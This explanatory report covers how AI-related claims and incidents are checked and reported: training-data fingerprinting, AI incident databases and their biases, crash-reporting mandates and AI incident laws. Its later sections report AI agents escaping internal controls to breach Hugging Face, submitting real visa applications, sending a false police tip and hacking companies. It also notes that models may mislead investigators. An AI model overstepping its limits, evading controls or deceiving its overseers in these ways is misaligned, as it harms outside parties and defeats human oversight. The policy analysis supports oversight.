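Some collections work by simple matching. Child protection bodies keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of illegal images so that companies can find copies without holding the images. An ordinary hash would miss a copy with even one pixel changed, so these lists mostly use hashes that tolerate small changes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, shrinks a picture, divides it into a grid and measures the changes in brightness in each square. A resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same numbers.

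In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method to check LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web images that developers had used to train image generators. He identified 3,226 entries as suspected child abuse material, and child protection bodies confirmed many of them. LAION, the organisation behind the list, had to withdraw it. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that matched the bodies' records. A description of the dataset could not have prompted this correction. However, the method cannot detect a newly generated image until somebody reports it and an analyst adds its fingerprint to the records.

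Nobody can publish the underlying images, so outsiders have to trust the people who choose them. These are mostly charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, which the government also funds and assigns duties. The American center hired an outside firm to check its list, and the firm found that 99.99 percent of the files met the legal definition. But in December 2008 the British foundation mistakenly put a Wikipedia page showing a 1976 rock album cover on a separate list of blocked addresses. It reversed the decision after four days, but only because a well-known website complained loudly.

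Checking against official collections of judgments requires no such trust, because anyone can read them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. In a London case in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in a claimant's papers did not exist. The High Court told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, including the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments.

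A court can therefore decide what counts as authoritative, but a case missing from the register may still be real. The National Archives' service opened only in 2022 and lacks many older judgments. A search also can't show whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for, so someone still has to read the judgment. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that draw on real databases and found that they still gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, often by citing a real case for something it did not decide.

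### Naming exactly what a model learned from

Source code can be checked for exact matches in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria started in 2016. It holds more than 20 billion files of publicly available code. Each file's identifier is a hash of its contents, so anyone with a copy can compute it without asking the archive. A folder's identifier is computed from the identifiers of everything inside it, so one short identifier can specify the exact contents of a project with a million files.

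In 2023 Software Heritage announced that developers who train models on its archive should identify the training data precisely, for instance by publishing the archive's identifiers for it, and should let authors opt out where possible. The BigCode project did so the next year for StarCoder2, a code-writing model whose training collection drew on more than three billion files. BigCode also offers a lookup service where programmers can enter their account name to see which of their projects are in the collection.

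The EU asks for much less. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission has supplied a form for it.

| Point of comparison | Software Heritage identifiers | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest thing it names | One version of one file | A dataset, or the web domain from which the developer copied |
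| What it leaves out | Everything except source code | Most websites, as developers need list only the top 10 percent of domains by volume copied, and small firms fewer |
| Whether an author can check her own work | Yes, exactly | Only whether the site is listed, not which pages |
| Whether a researcher can rebuild the data | Yes, from the archive | No |

A novelist whose book appears on a pirate site may therefore learn only that the developer copied something from that site. Someone with a small personal blog will probably learn nothing. The Commission has reasonable grounds for this, since developers treat their choice of data as a trade secret and a list of billions of web pages would be too long to read, although nobody would need to read it if a computer could search it.

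Developers could file identifiers for all their training files with a public office, which would keep the list closed and answer only yes or no when someone submits a particular file. This would keep the full mix of training data private and still give an author a definite answer. Exact matching would miss text that the developer had cleaned or cut up before training, so the office would also need looser fingerprints, like those used for images, and would have to accept some false matches. A harder problem is that the identifiers cannot prove the list is complete. A developer could leave out pirated books, and an official would discover this only by comparing the list with the company's own storage, which requires a legal power to inspect.

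## What do public collections of AI incidents record, and what do they miss?

Incident lists are even harder to check for completeness than a developer's list of training files, because nobody has a complete record of AI failures to compare them with. Two of the main public collections take their entries from the news, so they depend on what victims and journalists make public. Another covers automated driving and exists because the US road safety regulator orders companies to report incidents.

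### Two lists built from the news

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and editors decide what to do with it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment.

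An editor first looks for an existing entry on the same event and, if there is one, attaches the article to it. For a new event, the editor checks that something specific happened, that the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience and probably would not have happened without the AI system, and that the source is good enough. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who used it and who was harmed by it. The editors do not investigate, so an entry means only that somebody has made an allegation in public.

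One entry from September 2026 concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI program to transcribe an appointment. The program falsely wrote in her medical record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. If the doctor had corrected the draft before saving it, there would probably be no entry, because editors normally exclude errors that stay in private drafts. Editors count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker switching off a robot in time. They usually exclude cases where a robot detects its own fault and stops.

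The newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697 that month. The number of live entries is probably lower, since editors retire duplicates. Earlier in the year, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents, based on 5,866 submissions, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of those submissions. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what about a hundred people read.

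The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, replaces those readers with software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of AI harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard the irrelevant groups, label the rest as incidents or hazards, and write a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates.

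The published method for the OECD's incident monitor includes no human review of entries. It also gives two figures for the daily yield, about 10 in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, over six times as many incidents as in the volunteer database. The OECD calls its monitor an automated "media discourse monitor", which is accurate because it measures what the press writes about AI harm.

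### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Any one of them could exclude the refusal received by Ana, the tenant in the earlier example.

| Filter | What would have to happen in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that her score counted a dismissed eviction case |
| Attribution | Someone realises that the screening tool caused the refusal |
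| Recording | The letter, the score or the log survives |
| Disclosure | Ana or a lawyer takes the evidence to a journalist or a court |
| Capture | A contributor or a news-scanning program finds the resulting article |
| Scope | An editor or a model decides that the event meets the definition |

An incident has to pass all six filters to be recorded, so the losses multiply. If each filter let half the cases through, only one in 64 would become an entry. The real proportions are unknown and differ by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply in the United States to be recorded easily, and a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country to go unrecorded.

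Studies that use these databases report the same biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. That must be partly because so many people use ChatGPT and partly because stories about it attract readers. A small tenant-screening company could wrongly reject thousands of applicants without any news coverage.

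Harms that build up slowly are even less likely to appear, because they don't happen on a specific date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three collections and concluded that emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion were probably under-counted. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database one event at a time, so it cannot capture the loss of jobs to AI.

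Changes in press attention also affect the AI Incident Database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiar failures are reported less as they stop being news. According to the paper, under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

Duplicates inflate the totals. The OECD's software collects articles about an event for four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate entry. A death that leads to a lawsuit in the spring and a verdict in the autumn could therefore appear three times. Human editors are better at avoiding duplicates, but they often add events late. In September 2026 they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. He had been arrested almost four years earlier. The total for 2022 was therefore still growing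 in 2026, and the totals for recent years will grow too.

### Why a rising total does not show rising risk

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent, according to AI Index figures that the security firm RockCyber relays. Such figures soon reach the general press, and Booth (2026) cited the database's growth in TIME as a sign of AI's potential for harm. But the number of entries is the product of three things:

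entries = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the list

If AI use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harms recorded stays the same, the number of entries rises by half even though each use has become safer. If greater interest from journalists also doubles the share recorded, the number of entries triples.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one serious harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They searched both databases for matching entries, then estimated the true number of cases from published figures on chatbot use.

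| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
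| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The estimated risk in each conversation fell by nearly half, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. A regulator needs both estimates, the first to judge whether the products are improving and the second to decide how much help people need. Someone who counted OECD entries would instead conclude that the danger had grown almost tenfold.

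The estimates depend on data from one company, OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models responded well in difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to every chatbot in the United States. Errors in the number of users largely cancel out when one estimate is divided by the other, so the fall from 60 to 33 percent comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59 percent chance that use had grown while harm per use fell, and a 10 percent chance that both had grown. They could not classify the trend in the remaining 32 percent.

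Monthly figures are harder still to interpret. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government funds, collects reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape their users' control. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treated this as a sharp rise in such behaviour. Some of the increase may be real, but news that summer of agents breaking into other companies' systems probably made people quicker to notice and report odd behaviour. The count is also not adjusted for how many more agents were in use in July.

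### Estimating what is missing from two lists

Researchers could in principle estimate the number of AI incidents with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method with two lists of patients in place of the two catches.

Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list has caught 20 of the first list's 100, or one in five. If it catches one in five of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400:

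100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

The two lists together contain 160 different incidents, so about 240 are on neither. The overlap is so small that, allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 250 to 550.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose 4,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 400 of them. The first list includes a quarter of the 400, which is 100, and the second includes a fifth, which is 80. A fifth of the first list's 100 entries will also be on the second, so the overlap is again 20 and the estimate is again 400. That is the correct number of incidents the newspapers covered, but it leaves out the other 3,600, and nothing in either list would reveal the mistake.

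Famous cases make the estimate too low, because both lists are sure to include them. If they raised the overlap from 20 to 40, the estimate would drop from 400 to 200. Poor matching can also make it too high. If the two lists described ten of the 20 shared incidents too differently for anyone to match them, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would double to 800.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so comparing them would give far too low an estimate of total AI harm. A useful second list would have to come from outside the press, such as from hospital records, complaints to a housing regulator, or legally required reports.

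### Crash reports that a state compels

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named companies, now 106 of them, to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers driverless systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person must watch the road. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies have to report a crash only if the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

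A company must report when it learns of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it disputes the facts. It reports through an online form, within five days for the most serious crashes. NHTSA removes personal data and anything the company claims as confidential, adds numbers that link reports about the same crash, and publishes the results each month as a spreadsheet. NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on driverless vehicles (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

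The order removes two of the filters that keep Ana's refusal out of the databases, since neither a victim nor a journalist has to come forward. But the company still has to find out about the crash. Some manufacturers receive data from the car within moments, while others hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than another, even if its cars are at least as safe.

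NHTSA narrowed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing, as Consumer Reports pointed out. The crash must now involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or someone outside a car, such as a cyclist. Companies operating driverless cars no longer have to report damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle hit theirs. The deadline for reporting the worst crashes went from one day to five, and usually only one company now reports each crash.

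The last change improved the data by removing duplicates. Because of the others, nobody can compare totals from before and after June 2025, and NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive with different fields. A driver-assistance crash that wrecked the front of a car without setting off an airbag used to be counted and now is not, so a fall in reports could come from the new rules alone. A rise would be more informative, because the rules should have lowered the count. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reported that Tesla's monthly numbers were still reaching new records.

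Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that the written account can be valuable to safety researchers. For example, the published account in a Waymo report from June 2026, reproduced by The Machine Record, says that an SUV hit a driverless car from behind at high speed while the car was stopped at a red light, and that the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Without that account, a reader would see only a Waymo crash with a serious injury. The account also wrongly places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California. NHTSA publishes what companies submit, and it has declined to require independent checks because they would delay the reports.

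Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports and withholds the written account in 99.9 percent of them, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. But a September 2026 report on a driverless Tesla that drove over a pothole in Dallas has a readable account. For crashes with withheld accounts, Lambert's news site matches the remaining fields, such as the city, time and type of car, with local news stories about fatal accidents. Reporters can sometimes recover withheld details this way, but only for crashes that the news covered.

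Tesla's 85 percent is not evidence that its system is more dangerous. Lambert believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' drivers do, and NHTSA does not collect mileage. When commenters asked for it in 2026, the agency replied that the order was an early-warning tool and was not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA does use the reports as early warnings. They have led to numerous investigations, and investigators can demand the mileage later, but the public cannot. Waymo announced a total of 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026, so its total crash reports could have doubled over that time without any change in safety. One extra field for miles driven would let anyone calculate crash rates, the kind of calculation that Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together for chatbots.

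### Incidents that developers cannot see

AI developers know of far more incidents than any public list contains. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had found tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, most of them with no known harm in the real world. Many would not meet the AI Incident Database's definition. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that when reports stay inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse the incidents or hold the company accountable. The next section covers new laws that require the largest developers to report some incidents to governments.

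Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that developers' reports would miss much of the danger even if every developer were honest. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers based partly on how much computing power they use in training. Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, which has studied the behaviour of algorithms for more than a decade, and Zhang is a political scientist.

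Their main argument is that when someone downloads an open model's weights and runs them on a private machine, the developer receives no logs and has nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. This was a demonstration, not an attack, so the AI Incident Database would normally file it as an "issue". If a criminal did the same, the owners of the infected machines would be the first to know.

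Matias and Zhang also worry about widely used agents. By early 2026 people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and Meta's agent system Muse gained more than four million users soon after its release in September. Even an agent built on a modest model can do damage because of the tools and permissions its user gives it. Matias and Zhang therefore want the law to judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also want reporting to cover everyone between the developer and the user.

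They propose public infrastructure that makes reporting easy, common standards for describing and analysing incidents, and rules on conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate an incident. If so, investigators should not rely on an agent's own account of its actions and would need records from the websites and businesses it dealt with.

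The case for independent reports is strong, but outsiders usually see the damage and not its cause. The hotel owner in the earlier example could report her 60 empty rooms, but not which agent or model caused them. Reports can also be fabricated, as with the SQLite flaws, so an office has reason to ask for evidence, such as the hotel's booking log, and to check a sample of reports.

For cars, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and also lets anyone report a safety problem. Its staff use these public complaints, along with police and press reports, to check whether companies have reported the crashes they should. The OECD is developing an open submission process for its monitor, but it cannot compel companies to report incidents.

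An office that received reports from both developers and users could also make better use of the overlap calculation. Developers' reports would come mostly from their logs and users' reports from the people affected, so the two lists would not share the gaps in newspaper coverage. Severe incidents would still tend to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low, but officials could treat it as a minimum. If 20 of 80 user reports matched incidents among the 100 a developer had reported, officials could reasonably tell the developer that at least a few hundred incidents had probably taken place and ask why it had reported only 100.

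## What must AI developers tell governments when something goes wrong?

Few laws require AI developers to report incidents to a government, and those that do define an incident so narrowly that most of the best-known failures of 2026 did not qualify. The EU and California already require reports, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has demanded reports since October, though no statute backs the demand.

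### The duties in law

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, gives the reporting deadlines for general-purpose models and for the states. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | The same list | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Essentially California's |
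| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The national market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
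| Public access | None required | None required | An anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report by the office |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each country for makers | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

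California's definition of a reportable incident matters most in the United States, because New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for dangers such as an AI-run cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company and copies its files would normally fit none of the four.

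The EU's list for high-risk systems is the only one that might cover the case of Ana, the refused tenant. If she lived in the EU and the tool that screened her systematically turned away applicants of one ethnic origin, its maker would have to report this as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A letting agent who noticed the pattern would have to tell the maker and the authority. A single score that wrongly counted a dismissed case probably would not have to be reported. Like the duty to register, the duty to report does not apply until December 2027.

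Federal law in the United States imposes no general duty on AI developers to report incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, lists the partial substitutes. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule covers Google and Meta, and it will cover Anthropic if the share sale it filed for in October goes ahead. All 50 states also require companies to notify people after a breach that exposes certain personal data. An AI agent's intrusion into someone else's system can easily fall outside both rules, because it may be too small to matter to the developer's investors, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

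### What Washington has asked for since October

The federal measures followed a disclosure by Anthropic, which told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. Anthropic published a report on several such incidents the next day. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

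The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But Emil Michael, an under secretary of war and one of the task force's vice chairs, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A lab has reason to take this seriously, but it cannot know in advance which delay or omission would trigger the controls, and it has no obvious place to appeal.

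On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It assigned Michael to design the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

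The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also gives two definitions that the state laws lack.

- A *control incident* happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, so the Copilot flaw, in which a hidden instruction in an email made the assistant leak data, would not be a control incident.
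- A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, staff might find that a supposedly sealed test machine had an open internet connection that no agent had yet used.

These definitions are much wider than California's, since neither requires harm, but they have no legal force. The agencies ask labs to write their own severity criteria and scores, and list a common scale as future work, so two labs could classify the same event differently.

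Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the NIST practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices ask labs to open a channel where outsiders can report incidents, but they don't give a company whose servers an agent has entered a right to the lab's logs. The company would need those logs to work out what the agent had touched.

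On 2 November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists further work, including an update of the standard guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and a clearer division of duties among those who develop, deploy and use a model. In early December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

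Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the bills has passed, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

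### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. California officials said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI. This follows from the wording of the state's law, SB 53, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other ground for reporting was the clause on deception, which applies only if catastrophic risk has materially increased.

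OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably excludes the breach because the agents caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do cover cybersecurity breaches. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, developers should file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

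The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. On 4 December, Reuters, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. In Bovens's terms, the notice gave a forum with powers an occasion to ask questions. The vague European rule probably helped, because a company has good reason to report if it can't be sure it is exempt and risks a fine of 3 percent of its turnover. California's rule was clearer, but its officials had no report to ask questions about.

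OpenAI also published a technical report and let outside investigators examine the breach. GovAI says these voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. Neither the EU nor any state requires an independent investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes the state laws for requiring developers to report without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence they must keep, which means a developer could file on time and delete the logs a month later.

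California could catch more incidents by lowering its reporting threshold, but if its emergency services office had to read about every one of the tens of thousands of agent incidents, it would soon have a backlog like the National Vulnerability Database's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, includes how to triage incident information among the design choices California still has to make. One workable rule would be to require a report whenever an agent enters or alters a system outside the developer's control without permission. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it would exclude the thousands of odd actions that never leave the lab.

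### Three clocks in Anthropic's disclosures

The visa applications were less alarming. Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The table applies the definitions to both cases.

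| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California's critical safety incident | No, according to state officials | No, since nobody came to harm |
| EU serious incident, by the Act's own words | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not |
| Federal control incident (voluntary) | Yes | Very probably |

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows a weakness in the deadlines. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months.

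Suppose the model sent the tip on 15 July, and Anthropic found it on 25 September and told the police on 5 October. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took ten more to report it. If California's law had covered the event, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been a week late. The 72 days before discovery would not have counted under either law, because both deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident.

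A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well. Car makers' crash reports have the same flaw. A legislature can hardly punish a company for failing to report something it did not know about, but it could require every report to give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice, and ask for an explanation if the gap between the event and its discovery is long. It could also set a minimum standard of monitoring, such as a review of every test agent's outside connections within a week.

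Developers can also be slow to report an incident after they discover it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. A rule that names an address and accepts an incomplete first report would remove most excuses for such delays.

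### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules. The table lists each one alongside the cases and the most likely objection to it.

| Recommendation | What it would have changed | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Officials might have learned of weak test environments before agents escaped from them | Staff could drown in trivial reports |
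| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Both cases would clearly count, even though neither involved a customer | Labs provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose, and those results are not accidents |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The Hugging Face inquiry would not have depended on OpenAI's consent | Few people have the skills, and many of them work with the labs |
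| Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions | The Philadelphia police could have traced the tip themselves | An escaped agent may not carry an identifier |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators could reconstruct each step | Logs are bulky and may hold users' private data |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Anthropic and OpenAI would have risked less by reporting sooner | Negligent companies could hide behind them |
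| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Other labs could have looked for the same weakness | Details may help attackers and competitors |

The second recommendation is the least burdensome and fills the most obvious gap, since the year's best-known incidents happened before any customer was involved. Exempting behaviour that a test deliberately provokes in a sealed environment would meet the objection. Near misses are the hardest to handle. An office could collect them monthly on a short form and look for patterns, while serious cases went straight to an investigator. NHTSA already separates urgent crash reports from monthly ones.

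None of the seven would help much if only developers could report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, studied reporting systems in other sectors and recommended combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports. The police in Philadelphia held the false tip for more than two months before the AI's developer noticed. An office that took reports from recipients could have heard about it first, if someone had recognised that the tip came from an AI.

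Fischer and Presta are more concerned that companies still decide how, when and what to report, and mostly bear no responsibility when an agent hacks someone. The main federal hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who the attacker is if nobody told the agent to do it. This is a fair reading of one statute, but companies may be less protected than it suggests. Merken and Scarcella point out that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that concealed known dangers. A victim could also sue for negligence. No court has yet decided how far these legal options apply when an agent acts on its own, and each depends on evidence that the developer holds.

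### What protection buys in aviation

The incident reports most useful to other labs are also the most useful to someone suing the company. Hoefer notes that a candid account may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The company's lawyers will want to leave all this out, a problem aviation has dealt with for 50 years.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore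 handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form and writes a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the account and may call with questions. They then send the strip back as proof of filing, keep no copy of the name, and remove details that would identify the people involved. They put many of the accounts in a database that anyone can search. If a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it.

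A person who files a report gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation still goes on file. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

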